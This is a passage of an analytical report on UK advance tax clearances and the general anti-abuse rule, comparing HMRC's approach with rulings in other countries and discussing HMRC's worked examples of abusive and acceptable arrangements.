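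The guidance now gives one example, in which a clearance treats an item as plant (equipment, for tax purposes). If a design change replaces the item with a different asset with different properties, the company should report the change. If only the amount changes, HMRC does not regard the change as material. The example settles how to treat a change in cost, but it doesn't address timing. Deloitte wants the parties to agree in the clearance itself which changes the company must disclose.

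HMRC has a fair reason for refusing to give a complete list, because the importance of a fact depends on the tax question. The colour of a wall is irrelevant to almost every tax question, but whether the wall holds up the roof could decide whether it is equipment. Agreeing a list for each clearance, as Deloitte suggests, would largely solve this problem. Without an agreed list, a cautious company will report almost everything. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of only £5,000, which is trivial for any project large enough to use the service, but it could also lose the clearance.

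A reported change need not end the clearance. The company can make representations about whether and how far HMRC should modify it. Modifications generally apply only to the future and do not extend the clearance's term. HMRC says these limits are partly meant to prevent abuse through "piecemeal multiple amendments". Without them, a company could get clearance for a simple project and gradually amend it into one that HMRC would have rejected.

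A clearance can also stop applying when ownership changes. HM Treasury lets a clearance survive the sale of the company if the entity and the transaction stay the same and the clearance does not rely on key facts about the previous ownership. This does not extend to a sale of the asset alone. Someone buying the company would therefore need to read the clearance's assumptions as well as its conclusion.

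### A change in the law or in the authority's view

A British clearance protects the investor if HMRC changes its view of what the law means, but not if Parliament changes the law or the courts reject HMRC's reading. Under HMRC's draft guidance, a court decision ends protection only if it is binding and final, meaning that it comes from a court above the First-tier Tribunal and cannot be appealed further. A change in accepted accounting practice can also end protection if it forces HMRC to take a different view of the tax treatment.

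Court decisions pose a problem because judges normally declare what the law has always meant. A judgment in 2029 could therefore mean that a deduction claimed in 2027 was wrong. According to Deloitte, HMRC has said verbally that it does not expect to apply new case law retrospectively to clearances. Deloitte finds it unclear how this would work in practice, and an investor would want HMRC's position in writing.

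A few respondents to the consultation asked for "grandfathering", under which the old treatment would continue for investments already made. This would protect a company that has built a factory and cannot undo the investment when the law changes, but two companies with identical factories would then pay different amounts of tax, one of them under a reading that the courts had rejected. HM Treasury did not adopt the proposal. A company with a clearance must raise legal developments with HMRC, which aims to remove only the parts of the clearance that are no longer valid. For example, a judgment on equipment deductions would not affect an answer on VAT.

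In Australia, a private ruling can bind the Commissioner even if it misstated the law, so a later judgment that exposes the mistake does not by itself remove the protection. The Commissioner also has only a narrow power to revise a ruling once the taxpayer has started to carry out the scheme. However, a ruling does not protect the taxpayer against an amendment that changes the substance of the law.

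In the United States, the IRS may revoke a letter ruling if it was wrong or no longer matches the agency's position. Section 7805(b)(8) of the tax code lets the IRS limit how far back the revocation applies. Under its published procedure, it will generally not revoke retroactively against the taxpayer who requested the ruling if all of these conditions hold:

- The taxpayer did not misstate or omit controlling facts.
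- The facts when the transaction took place were not materially different from those in the ruling.
- The applicable law has not changed.
- The IRS originally issued the ruling for a proposed transaction.
- The taxpayer relied on it in good faith, and retroactive revocation would harm the taxpayer.

These conditions protect an honest applicant if the IRS changes its position, but they help much less if Congress or the Supreme Court changes the law.

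### Three changes to one project

Suppose a company plans a £1.2 billion battery factory. It will spend £80 million on dry rooms, sealed enclosures that keep moisture away from the battery cells, and borrow £200 million from a domestic bank. A ruling confirms that the company may deduct the cost of the dry rooms as equipment, and that it need not withhold tax from the interest because the bank is domestic.

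The dry rooms eventually cost £95 million. The company then replaces the bank with an overseas investment fund. An auditor also discovers that, before applying for the ruling, the company had agreed that the supplier would return £30 million of the price, described as a marketing fee. The company did not disclose this agreement in its application.

| Test | Cost overrun | New lender | Undisclosed side agreement |
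|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate expectation | Ruling survives | Equipment answer survives; interest answer does not cover the fund | No protection on the dry rooms |
| Advance Tax Certainty Service | Clearance survives | Equipment answer survives; HMRC may revoke or modify the interest answer | HMRC may revoke the equipment answer, possibly from the start |
| Australian material difference | Ruling survives | Equipment answer survives; interest answer has no effect for the fund | Equipment answer has no effect |
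| American revocation rules | Ruling survives | Equipment answer survives; interest answer does not cover the fund | IRS may revoke the equipment answer retroactively |

Despite the overrun, the ruling still protects the company, but only if it built the dry rooms it had described. If the company spent the extra £15 million on concrete walls that also support the roof, it has built a different asset and needs to apply for a new ruling.

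The lender affects only the answer on interest, and even that would probably still apply if the company had moved to another domestic bank on similar terms. But if the overseas fund also bought the dry rooms and leased them back to the company, the answer on equipment would be in doubt too. A company can apply for clearance before it has settled its financing, but HMRC then expects to review the assumptions in more detail when the clearance is due for renewal.

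The side agreement differs from the overrun, which changed the amount the company actually spent. Because of the refund, the company never bore £30 million of the stated price. At a 25% tax rate, the deduction for that £30 million is worth £7.5 million. The company could have more than this at stake, because without the ruling the authority can also reopen whether the dry rooms are equipment at all, which affects £20 million in tax on the original price. If the company had disclosed the refund, it could have asked for a ruling on the £50 million it actually meant to spend.

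If the company had made the side agreement after receiving the ruling, its application would have been complete and true. Its failure would have been carrying out a different transaction and, in Britain, not reporting it. A business that got advance clearance for an AI product and later changed its instructions to the model would be in a similar position.

### Why purpose is the hardest fact to disclose

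The purpose of a deal is harder to describe than a dry room, which an engineer can describe completely enough for an official to classify. The people who approved the deal may have had different reasons, and none of them may have written them down. The company's later actions can also change how its reasons look. For example, selling the factory to a related company a year later would make the original explanation harder to believe, even if it was true at the time.

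Suppose the battery company borrowed the £200 million instead of issuing shares, and the loan saves £12 million in tax. The board paper has two pages on control of the company and one line on tax. In an email, the finance director tells a colleague that the tax saving was the deciding factor. The company encloses the board paper with its application, but not the email. The email is irrelevant to the question about dry rooms, but if the company had asked HMRC to confirm that saving tax was not a main purpose of the loan, it could be the most important document in the file.

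An applicant could leave out that email without meaning to deceive. The company may never have searched the finance director's messages, or may regard the board's stated reasons as the real ones. The most revealing papers may be confidential legal advice, and the Advance Tax Certainty Service asks applicants only for the advice they are happy to disclose. This helps to explain why HM Treasury cited the level of investigation that purpose tests need when it excluded them from the service.

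The statutory clearances for share exchanges cover purpose despite these difficulties, but they are easier to challenge later because applicants must disclose "considerations" as well as facts. If, after the deal, HMRC finds an email like the finance director's, it can argue that the clearance was void from the start. An applicant who wants the clearance to last therefore has good reason to enclose its most damaging documents, even though HMRC might then refuse.

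## Whether to give advance clearance under a general anti-avoidance rule

HMRC will not confirm in advance that Britain's general anti-abuse rule does not apply to a transaction. The government adopted this position in 2012, before Parliament passed the rule, and HMRC kept it when opening the Advance Tax Certainty Service in 2026. France, Poland, Australia, New Zealand and Canada all let taxpayers ask in advance whether their own general rules apply. Purpose is hard to disclose in those countries too, so this difficulty cannot fully explain the British refusal.

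### Aaronson's case for a rule without clearance

In December 2010 the government asked Graham Aaronson, a leading tax barrister, to study whether Britain should have a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR). Earlier proposals had failed, most recently in 1998. Rudge Revenue Review's *The Philosopher's Stone, or the Emperor's New Clothes* (2012), a critique by tax advisers, says they failed because businesses objected that a GAAR would make tax unpredictable, and the revenue authorities would not pay for the accepted solution, a comprehensive clearance system.

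According to Tax Journal's *Anti abuse rule will safeguard centre ground responsible tax planning says Aaronson*, Aaronson thought that a "broad spectrum" GAAR would endanger responsible tax planning unless taxpayers could get clearance. But he thought a clearance system would take up a great deal of taxpayers' and HMRC's resources. It would also give HMRC a discretionary power in practice, making it "the arbiter of the limits of responsible tax planning". He therefore recommended a narrower rule aimed only at contrived schemes, so that taxpayers in the "centre ground" of planning would not need clearance.

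Rudge Revenue Review objects that Aaronson recorded no evidence or reasoning for that last step, and tests his draft on two invented taxpayers. Mr Domus moves into a flat before selling it, purely to get the tax relief for main residences. Mr Aedificator transfers his trade to a company to pay less tax. The critique regards both arrangements as ordinary planning, but finds no clear standard in the draft that would require a court to call them reasonable.

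HMRC has since settled the second case in its guidance, where it uses the hairdresser example to accept the choice between trading alone and trading through a company. A published statement was enough there because thousands of people make the same choice. The harder cases fall between the centre ground and the worst schemes. CMS's *The future of tax avoidance* objects that Aaronson considered those two extremes but not the planning in between.

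David Harkness of Clifford Chance gives an example of such planning in Tax Journal's *Special focus* (2012), a collection of practitioners' views on the draft rule. Someone who sells shares in a takeover may receive loan notes, which are the buyer's promise to pay later. Under some rules, the seller may have to pay tax on the gain even if the buyer goes bust and never pays. Advisers therefore often add an option to repay the notes in foreign currency. Nobody intends to use the option, but it moves the notes into a different tax category. Harkness asks whether adding it is reasonable when it prevents an unfair charge, and whether it would still be reasonable if the seller used it to build up more tax relief. HMRC's guidance broadly answers the first question, since it does not generally treat steps to escape an inappropriate charge as abusive. A clearance would be useful for the second, because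 the answer depends on why the seller wanted the option.

The government nevertheless accepted Aaronson's conclusion. Its June 2012 consultation document, which TaxGuru reproduces, also rejected a modest extension he had suggested, which would have let taxpayers use the existing statutory clearance procedures to ask about the GAAR as well. The government objected that this would help only in particular circumstances. It also expected people to apply under those procedures just to get an answer on the GAAR, at considerable cost to HMRC.

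The document also argued that if there is real doubt about whether the GAAR applies, there is also doubt about whether the arrangement secures its tax benefit, and HMRC did not offer clearance in such cases. Taken literally, this denies taxpayers clearance because of the very uncertainty that leads them to need it. A more sympathetic reading is that HMRC did not want to help people find out whether doubtful planning would work.

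The government said that HMRC discussed commercial arrangements with large businesses and wealthy individuals and confirmed, where appropriate, that it did not regard a deal as avoidance. Bradley Phillips of Herbert Smith wrote in Tax Journal that taxpayers might accept the lack of a clearance system only if HMRC actually gave these confirmations, and in time for the deal. A small business with no official assigned to it could not ask for such a confirmation.

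### What HMRC excludes now

The manual for the Advance Tax Certainty Service excludes the GAAR by name. HMRC also refuses to give clearance on provisions with headings such as "anti-avoidance" or "targeted anti-avoidance rule", or on any main purpose or motive test. It also excludes transactions that it considers to be for the purpose of avoiding tax. These exclusions leave a large gap because purpose tests appear throughout company taxation. A developer can get a binding answer that an asset qualifies for a deduction and still not know whether a purpose test will deny the deduction.

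HM Treasury has given two different reasons for this. In its March 2025 consultation, it wanted to provide "the maximum certainty possible without undermining anti-avoidance rules", and expected this aim to limit what the service could say about main purpose tests. In its November response, it instead cited the amount of investigation needed. HMRC could deal with that by asking for more documents and taking longer, but this would not help if the worry is that clearances would weaken deterrence.

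In some cases HMRC already gives indirect assurance about the GAAR. For example, an unquoted trading company that buys back its own shares can ask HMRC to confirm that avoiding tax is not a main purpose of the purchase. HMRC's GAAR guidance says that granting such a clearance after full disclosure may signify that HMRC accepts the transaction had no material tax avoidance purpose. In that case HMRC could not use the GAAR against the transaction, even under a tax provision that the clearance did not mention. This assurance is not available for every transaction. A company building a power station, for example, cannot get it.

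### Countries that answer the question

France has had a ruling procedure for abuse of law since the 1980s. Under article L. 64 of its code of tax procedures, the authority can disregard a transaction that is fictitious, or one that exploits the literal wording of a provision, against its drafters' intention, solely to reduce tax. The penalty can reach 80% of the tax. Article L. 64 B lets a taxpayer consult the central administration in writing before signing the contracts, if the taxpayer supplies everything needed to judge what the transaction really involves. If the administration does not answer within six months, it can no longer use the abuse of law procedure against that transaction. Article L. 64 A, which applies to transactions from 2020, extends the procedure to those whose main purpose is to reduce tax, and taxpayers can ask for a ruling in the same way.

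Under the French deadline, the authority bears the consequences of its own delay, so an overworked office could let an abusive scheme through by failing to reply. But silence protects only the transaction the taxpayer described, and only if the description was complete. Even then, the authority can still argue that the transaction fails under ordinary tax law.

Poland introduced its general anti-avoidance rule in July 2016, along with a "protective opinion" for taxpayers who want to know whether the rule applies to them. The Head of the National Revenue Administration has six months to decide, and the application costs 20,000 zlotys (about £4,000). The applicant must describe the transaction's purposes, its economic justification and the tax benefits it will produce. The authority publishes both opinions and refusals after removing details that identify the applicant, and a taxpayer who is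 refused can go to an administrative court. Officials decline to give a cheaper, ordinary ruling if they have good reason to suspect that the general rule might apply.

Australia handles clearance under its general anti-avoidance rule, Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, through its normal private ruling system. Whether Part IVA applies depends on whether a person had the sole or dominant purpose of obtaining a tax benefit. The Commissioner can rule on this, but the applicant should raise it expressly, since a ruling on another provision does not stop the Commissioner from using Part IVA later. The Act lists eight matters for deciding on purpose, including the scheme's form and substance, its financial effects, and how the taxpayer carried it out. An application therefore has to cover these matters, and officials can decline to rule if they would have to assume too much about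 the future.

In New Zealand, a private binding ruling can state that the general anti-avoidance rule, section BG 1 of the Income Tax Act 2007, does not apply to the arrangement described. Since the Supreme Court's *Ben Nevis* decision in 2008, the central issue has been whether the arrangement, viewed in a commercially and economically realistic way, uses the legislation as Parliament contemplated. Officials can judge much of this from the contracts and cash flows, so they have less need to know what the directors said to each other.

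Canada's revenue agency also gives rulings on the country's general anti-avoidance rule, although no statute requires it to give rulings. In a favourable ruling, the agency commonly states that it will not apply the rule to the proposed transactions. Officials can first consult a committee with members from the agency and the finance and justice departments. Since Canada broadened the rule in 2024, the rule can apply if a tax benefit was one of the main purposes of a transaction, and a penalty of 25% of the benefit may follow. Companies therefore have more reason to seek a ruling, and the agency has a harder question to answer, because many commercial deals have tax among their main purposes.

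Under India's Income-tax Act 1961, the rulings authority could not admit a question about a transaction that appeared on its face to be designed to avoid tax. Applying this bar to every question about avoidance would have turned away the taxpayers who most needed an answer. Parliament therefore created a separate route, exempt from the bar, for asking whether a proposed arrangement is an "impermissible avoidance arrangement" under the Indian GAAR. The Income-tax Act 2025, which replaced the older Act in April 2026, continues the system of advance rulings. But the rulings do not give applicants much certainty, because they have not bound the tax department since the Board for Advance Rulings took over in 2021, and either side can appeal to the High Court.

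The United States is closer to Britain, since the Internal Revenue Service ordinarily refuses to rule on whether its economic substance doctrine applies.

### Who decides where avoidance begins

Supporters of clearance argue that, under the rule of law, people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. Aaronson opposed clearance on similar grounds, fearing that it would let HMRC decide which tax planning was acceptable.

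HMRC already has much of the power over taxpayers that a clearance system would give it. The CFO's *The GAAR report* (2011) states that the bodies Aaronson consulted were "without exception" concerned about potential abuse by HMRC, and feared in particular that officials might threaten to use the GAAR to put pressure on taxpayers whose planning was not abusive. A taxpayer threatened in this way has to pay or go through a dispute lasting years. HMRC would have less power over taxpayers if they could apply for clearance beforehand and challenge a refusal before a judge.

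Aaronson's objection is strongest against a clearance system with no appeal, in which HMRC's refusal would end the deal. It carries less weight in Poland and Australia, where courts can review the answer. Britain also lets companies take a refused share exchange clearance to a tribunal. But an appeal takes too long for many deals, so in practice officials would still decide most cases.

Judith Freedman, a tax professor at Oxford and a member of Aaronson's study group, defends the rule in Tax Journal on different grounds. She argues that a principle cannot spell out the result of every transaction, and that the draft GAAR offered more predictability than the fluctuating case law it would supplement. This is a good reply to critics who wanted a precise statute, but it is not an argument against clearance, because clearing one transaction leaves the principle as general as before.

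### Investment and the cost of officials

Association of Corporate Treasurers' *ACT response GAAR consultation Sept 2012* (2012) asked for a clearance process and warned that a badly designed GAAR could put off foreign investors, who might react to the mere impression that Britain was hostile to business. The government expected no significant effect on the wider economy, because it was aiming the rule at a small number of artificial schemes. Both were forecasts, and comparing countries with and without clearance would not settle the matter, since investment also depends on tax rates, markets and much else. The effect is probably concentrated in large deals with thin margins, where lenders ask for written proof of the tax treatment even if the advisers are confident.

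Giving clearances takes skilled staff and time. HM Treasury said that even HMRC's new service, which excludes questions of purpose, would require HMRC to recruit highly skilled tax professionals, of whom Britain has few. The Treasury planned for dozens of projects a year, and a GAAR clearance open to everyone would attract far more applicants. Poland and France give officials six months for each case, about twice as long as HMRC hopes to take on average in its new service.

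However, the cost argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that a narrow rule needs no clearance. If the GAAR plainly does not apply to normal business, few honest taxpayers should need to ask about it. If HMRC expects more applications than it could handle, the boundary may be less plain than the government says. Both claims can be true only if many people would ask about safe transactions, perhaps because a bank or a buyer wanted a letter for the file. HMRC could answer most of those requests quickly, or refuse them and refer the applicant to published guidance.

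French experience also counts against the claim that a narrow rule makes clearance unnecessary. For decades the main French rule covered only fictitious transactions and those with an exclusively tax purpose, yet the legislature still thought that taxpayers should be able to ask for clearance. The double reasonableness test arguably makes the British rule even narrower, which reduces the number of people who need clearance but does little for someone whose transaction is close to the rule's boundary.

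### Early correction and testing the limits

Clearance lets an authority stop a bad transaction before anyone has lost money. If officials object to one step in a reorganisation, the company can remove it and go ahead. Under the British GAAR, the advisory panel considers a case only after HMRC has proposed to counteract the tax advantage, by which time the taxpayer has usually filed a return and spent the saving. An earlier warning would most help the unwary and the badly advised. Simon Wilks of PwC predicted in Tax Journal that penalties would fall mainly on them, because anyone who had taken good advice was less likely to count as careless.

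The same exchange of letters could help a promoter, who could replace each step HMRC objected to and reapply until HMRC had no objections left. A promoter learns less from a refusal without reasons, but an honest company then doesn't know what to change. Poland publishes its refusals to guide other taxpayers, and accepts that promoters will read them too. Britain accepts a similar risk after a scheme has been used, because HMRC publishes panel opinions that explain why the scheme was unreasonable. However, a promoter has to describe the scheme in full to apply, and officials can use that description to propose a change in the law before anyone sells the scheme widely.

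### Whether officials can judge purpose beforehand

HM Treasury's point about investigation is stronger for some purpose tests than for others. In *BlackRock Holdco 5* (2024), the Court of Appeal treated the unallowable purpose rule for company loans as depending on the company's own subjective purposes. An official would have to find out what the directors wanted, which might mean reading years of emails. HMRC will give at most a low-risk view on that rule.

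The GAAR's objective test does not require an official to know the taxpayer's private motives. Suppose a company sells a building to an unconnected pension fund at market value and rents it back at a market rent. An official can judge the likely purpose of the deal from the price, the lease and the company's need for cash. Knowing that a director privately wanted the tax saving would add little. The official would still need to know about any side agreement to undo the sale, but a ruling on any other tax question carries the same risk that the applicant has left out a relevant fact.

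Australia and New Zealand also use largely objective tests, which probably makes it easier for them to rule. The British statutory clearances also count against HM Treasury's argument, because they settle the purpose of a share exchange within weeks. A novel financing structure for a nuclear plant would take much longer than a familiar deal like this. That is a good reason to set a longer deadline and a higher fee for complicated cases, and to refuse some of them, but not to refuse every question about purpose.

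### Designs between refusal and a full clearance system

A fee would pay for some of the extra officials and discourage casual applications. HM Treasury got mixed responses when it consulted on charging for the Advance Tax Certainty Service, and decided against a fee for now, but will reconsider after the first year. Fees are a poor way of keeping out promoters. A charge of £4,000, like the Polish one, is trivial to someone hoping to save £2 million in tax, but would take more than a quarter of a £15,000 relief from a small business. A charge that rose with the tax at stake would be fairer, although the applicant and the tax authority might then disagree about the amount.

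Authorities can also refuse hypothetical questions. Under its new service, HMRC rejects applications about transactions that are speculative or not under serious consideration, and an applicant has to show that spending is imminent or that its management has approved the project. The same condition on GAAR clearances would stop a promoter from testing ten versions of a scheme before finding a client, but a promoter that already had ten clients could still test a version through each of them unless HMRC compared applications and treated near-copies as one.

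Aaronson hoped that an independent panel would make up for the lack of clearance. Tax Journal's *Perspectives GAAR report* ranked the panel among the most important safeguards and reported that businesses feared the government would water it down. The June 2012 draft put HMRC officials on the panel, and Eloise Walker of Pinsent Masons doubted in Tax Journal that they could resist pressure from their colleagues. Gauke (2012) then announced in a written statement to Parliament (*Wednesday 7th November 2012*) that HMRC would have no representative on the panel.

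The panel could in principle give opinions before a transaction as well as after it. Walker's other worry would then become more pressing, because a panel member with the right industry experience might work for the applicant's competitor and would learn about the deal while it was still secret. The government also refused to let the panel's opinions bind HMRC, arguing that only courts should make binding decisions about tax law. An advisory role would avoid that objection, because the panel would only tell HMRC whether a proposed deal looked reasonable, and HMRC would decide whether to bind itself, as it does with every other clearance. Canada's committee has a comparable advisory role, though its members are all officials.

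HMRC could also limit a GAAR clearance to stated facts. The clearance could list facts that make a tax purpose unlikely, and lapse if any of them turned out to be false. For the company selling its building, these might be that the buyer is unconnected, that the price matches an independent valuation, that nobody has agreed to reverse the sale, and that the company will not buy the building back within five years. An auditor could check each of these later without finding out what the directors were thinking. A clearance that simply assumed saving tax was not a main purpose would be useless, because that is the question the company needs answered. Listing facts would work less well for the unallowable purpose rule, because a company could meet every condition and still have borrowed to save tax.

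## Worked examples of abusive and acceptable arrangements

HMRC will not clear a transaction under the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR), but Part D of its GAAR guidance consists of worked examples that taxpayers can compare with their own plans. According to Tax Journal's *HMRC publishes guidance general anti-abuse rule* (2013), Part D took up 136 of almost 200 pages when the guidance first appeared. Part D now has 32 main examples, many based on real schemes.

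### What Part D binds

Section 211(2) of the Finance Act 2013 requires courts and tribunals to take Part D into account because the GAAR Advisory Panel has approved it. A judge must therefore consider any relevant example but need not reach the same answer. HMRC must still prove that the arrangement is abusive.

The Act refers to the guidance that the panel had approved when the taxpayer entered into the arrangement. HMRC's web page *Tax avoidance* therefore tells readers to use the edition from that time, and it keeps the earlier editions available. It dates the latest version to 16 July 2021, which is also the date of HMRC's current Part E, on procedure, but Part D appears unchanged since 11 September 2020.

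An acceptable example gives a taxpayer much less protection than a ruling. HMRC warns that it has not approved every similar arrangement, and that it may challenge a non-abusive arrangement under other tax rules. Someone who copies an acceptable example could therefore escape the GAAR and still lose the tax relief. The warning would also make it hard to claim a legitimate expectation, because such a claim requires a statement without relevant qualification.

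A member of the committee that drafted the guidance welcomed it in Tax Research UK's *The argument that tax avoidance is legal is now dead and gone* (2013), although he had wanted different legislation. The title is overstated, because Part D is not meant to define tax avoidance in general.

### Paying trust beneficiaries in a chosen order

One of the acceptable examples concerns an offshore trust worth £4 million, with £2.5 million of gains that nobody has yet paid tax on. Two of its beneficiaries live in Britain and two live abroad. The trustees want to close the trust and pay each beneficiary £1 million.

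Under the rules in the example, British residents pay capital gains tax on capital they receive from the trust, up to the amount of its gains. Payments to people abroad also use up the gains, even though those people pay no British tax. If the trustees pay everyone in the same year, each British beneficiary is taxed on £625,000. If they pay the beneficiaries abroad first and the British ones a year later, the first payments use up £2 million of the gains, and each British beneficiary is taxed on £250,000. At an illustrative tax rate of 20%, the delay saves the two British beneficiaries £150,000 in total.

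HMRC would not use the GAAR here. The charge is meant to tax gains when a British beneficiary receives them, and the law deliberately sets the order in which payments use up those gains. The trustees have chosen the cheapest of several ordinary ways to close the trust. HMRC's only condition is that the beneficiaries abroad actually keep their money.

In the next example, a mother living abroad has set up a trust that owns, through a company, a £10 million house where her son lives in Britain. If the trustees gave him the house directly, he would pay tax on £4 million of gains. Instead, she adds £4 million in cash to the trust, and the trustees pay it back to her in the same tax year, which uses up the gains. The son receives the house the following year, free of capital gains tax. HMRC would treat this as abusive because the mother always expected her money back. It says the position would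 be different if she had made a genuine gift and the trustees had later decided, independently, to pay the cash to other beneficiaries.

### An artificial loss on life insurance

The abuse is much plainer in the case of David Mayes, who used a marketed scheme largely carried out in 2003. A Jersey resident bought life insurance policies and transferred them to a Luxembourg company, which paid very large extra premiums into them and withdrew the same money about four weeks later.

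The tax rules allowed only a small part of the premiums to be deducted from an early withdrawal from a policy. The Luxembourg company's withdrawal therefore produced a large paper gain, on which it owed no British tax. A British partnership then acquired the policies and sold them to Mayes for about £133,000. When he cashed them in for about £2,000, the rest of the premiums counted, which produced a paper loss reversing the earlier gain. Mayes claimed a deduction of almost £2 million.

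The relief existed to correct a paper gain that proved too large by the time a policy ended. It reduced only higher-rate income tax, so the claim would have been worth roughly £350,000 at the rates of the time. Mayes won in the High Court and the Court of Appeal because the judges found no purpose in these mechanical rules that would let them ignore the steps, but Lord Justice Toulson said the consequences were "obviously not foreseen or intended by the legislature".

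HMRC says the GAAR would apply to such a scheme today. The top-up and withdrawal were contrived, nobody had paid tax on the original gain, and Mayes had suffered no economic loss beyond the cost of the scheme. HMRC had already lost the argument about what the statute meant, so the example shows that the GAAR can apply to schemes that succeed under ordinary interpretation.

### A borderline loan to a family trust

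In another example, HMRC sets out nine ways in which R, a man domiciled abroad, might pay for a house in Britain. It describes the seventh as "a borderline case".

R set up a trust many years ago, and he and his adult children have benefited from it. The trustees want a British house for the family's visits. They could afford to buy one without borrowing, but they borrow the whole price from an offshore company that R owns. The loan is interest-free, repayable on demand and secured on the house.

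Under the law in the example, inheritance tax applied to R's assets in Britain but not to those abroad. If the trustees can deduct the debt from the value of the house, little or nothing is left to tax, while R's company still owns the right to repayment. At a 40% rate and before any allowances, the deduction could save up to £2 million on a £5 million house when R dies. HMRC does not accept that the debt is deductible, so R could lose the saving even if the arrangement is not abusive.

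The tax was meant to cover assets in Britain, net of debts, but not foreign assets. In R's favour, the trust is old and has real beneficiaries besides him, and the loan is one straightforward step. People also lend to trusts for reasons unrelated to tax, and these trustees may want to keep their cash available. HMRC accepts that some observers would find the loan unreasonable while others would reasonably disagree, so the double reasonableness test may protect it.

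Suppose instead that R created the trust a month before the purchase, still for himself and his children, and funded it with enough money to buy the house. HMRC says the position "might well be different" if the trust were not already established, and that a loan to a new trust might be a contrived step. An adviser could reasonably tell R to expect a challenge.

It is less clear that R would lose. HMRC says the GAAR would apply to its last two options, but both have features that R's new trust lacks. In one, R puts cash into a new trust and borrows it back, through a company, to buy the house himself. In the other, a relative sets up a trust with about £1,000 to own the house, and a second trust, funded by R, lends it the purchase price, which can be recovered only from the house. R's month-old trust falls between these options and the borderline one. HMRC does not say how old a trust must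 be to count as established, so the example is even less help with a three-year-old trust.

### How the examples age

HMRC wrote almost all the examples for the first edition in April 2013. Its *Part D Notes on amendments to 15 April 2013 GAAR guidance* (2015) records one new example, about a director who extracts £1 million from an employee trust through loans that later cancel out. The examples had no substantive review for the following edition, according to its *Part D notes on amendments to 30 January 2015 GAAR guidance* (2017). HMRC then added a general warning that some of the legislation had changed, as its *Part D notes on amendments to 31 March 2017 GAAR guidance* (2020) explains.

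Two examples also include notes about changes in the law. In one, a grandfather sets up seven trusts on seven consecutive days, with £100 in each, and leaves each trust £250,000 in his will. Each trust gets its own tax-free band, which would not have happened if he had created them all on the same day. HMRC had lost a case on this practice and left the law alone, so it treated the practice as accepted. Parliament changed the rules in 2015, and the same plan would not produce the same saving today.

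Other examples have no such note, although the law behind them has also changed. Since April 2018, payments to beneficiaries abroad have generally not used up a trust's gains, so the trustees with four beneficiaries could no longer save tax by paying in two stages. The example of R's loan is also out of date. Inheritance tax has applied to many loans that finance British homes since April 2017, even if the lender is abroad, and a test based on years of residence replaced domicile in April 2025.

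HMRC's reasoning in these cases is still useful, but an old example may be a poor defence for a new plan. HMRC treats it as a sign of abuse when someone exploits a gap in a rule that Parliament passed to stop a particular practice. Trustees who found a way around the 2018 change would therefore struggle to rely on an example written before it.

The panel's published opinions provide newer examples, and HMRC has referred readers of Part D to them since 2020. Some opinions concern schemes that Part D already covers. In one of the 2013 examples, a widow in poor health puts money into a new company that does no business and gives the shares to an employee trust. The gift qualifies for an inheritance tax exemption, and her children can benefit from the trust after her death. HMRC calls this abusive because Parliament meant the exemption for the employees of a genuine business, and the company's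 only employees are the widow and her advisers.

HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026) concerns a similar plan, in which people acquire shares in a company and give them to an employee trust. In another opinion of the same date, also published by HMRC, the panel considered gifts of shares in an existing company and found that they were not a reasonable course of action. That second opinion makes it harder for an adviser to argue that the widow's plan was abusive only because her company was created for the scheme.

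These opinions have limits as examples. Three panel members write each one, and they do not consider every part of the GAAR test. HMRC also chooses which cases to refer, so the opinions are probably a better guide to what is abusive than to what is safe. A court must take into account the panel's opinion on the arrangement it is judging. It may also consider an opinion on a similar scheme if that opinion was public when the taxpayer entered into the arrangement.

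### Canadian, New Zealand and American examples

Canada's tax department published its examples in Information Circular 88-2 in October 1988, soon after the Canadian GAAR took effect, and added a supplement in 1990. In one example, the owner of an unincorporated business transfers it to a company mainly to obtain the lower tax rate for small businesses. The department accepts this as consistent with the Act. It also accepts an arrangement in which a profitable parent company borrows money and invests it in a loss-making subsidiary so that the parent can use the interest deduction immediately.

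The circular is only a statement of the department's views, and its short answers are easy to read but harder to apply after the law changes. The Supreme Court of Canada did not interpret the GAAR until 2005, and Parliament broadened it in 2024. A company relying on an example from 1988 has to work out for itself whether the conclusion still holds.

New Zealand's Inland Revenue has published tax avoidance scenarios since 2014 and reissued some in 2023 alongside a new statement of its general approach. The scenarios give Inland Revenue's opinion but, unlike its rulings, do not bind it. Each scenario works through the *Ben Nevis* test, which makes the reasoning easier to follow than in the Canadian circular.

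Under that test, a business structure can be acceptable even when the way somebody uses it is not. In *Penny v Commissioner of Inland Revenue* (2011), two surgeons had transferred their practices to companies owned by family trusts. New Zealand's Supreme Court had no objection to the companies themselves, but it found tax avoidance because the surgeons paid themselves artificially low salaries. The Canadian small-business example does not cover what the owner does after setting up the company.

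The examples in the American partnership anti-abuse regulation, which the Treasury issued in 1994, have a stronger legal status because they are part of the regulation itself. The regulation allows the IRS to recast a transaction if a principal purpose of using the partnership is to reduce tax substantially in a way that conflicts with the partnership rules.

In one example, a man owns land that cost $100 and is now worth $60. He forms a partnership with his brother and his brother's wife. He contributes the land and they contribute $60 in cash, which the partnership invests. He later leaves the partnership and takes the investment, which the rules treat as having cost him $100. He sells it for $60 and claims a $40 loss. The partnership then sells the land, and his relatives claim another $40 loss. The family has deducted $80 for a $40 loss, which the regulation treats as an abuse.

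In the next example, an investor leaves a genuine investment partnership. The investor and the manager choose which securities the investor will take, with a principal purpose of gaining a tax advantage from the same set of rules. The regulation still permits this because the partnership is genuine and the rules deliberately let partners choose whether to adjust the tax cost of the remaining assets. Purpose alone did not decide the outcome in either this example or the previous one.

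American examples also become outdated. Congress changed the partnership rules in 2004, so relatives generally can no longer use a loss that built up before another partner contributed the land. The regulation also provides that adding or removing a fact may change the result of any example.

### Clear cases and reasoning by analogy

Most of these examples may be too clear-cut to help a taxpayer with a difficult case. HMRC accepts that clearly abusive and clearly acceptable arrangements are usually easy to identify, and that the difficulty lies in between. Yet it treats 18 of its 32 examples as abusive and 13 as acceptable, and only the one about R's house includes a case it calls borderline. All five examples in the income tax part are abusive, so a taxpayer has no acceptable plan there to compare with their own.

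Whoever writes an example can also decide what its characters intended. HMRC can state that the mother expected her £4 million back. In a real dispute, she might say that she had made a gift and the trustees had later chosen to return it, and whether she had expected the money back could be the main question for the court.

The acceptable examples show that an artificial step does not by itself make a plan abusive. At least five include a step that HMRC considers contrived or abnormal. In one, the owner of a building learns that capital gains tax will soon fall, delays the contract of sale until after the cut, and lets the buyer move in rent-free in the meantime. HMRC calls the delay contrived but accepts it, because the law taxes the gain at the rate in force on the date of the contract.

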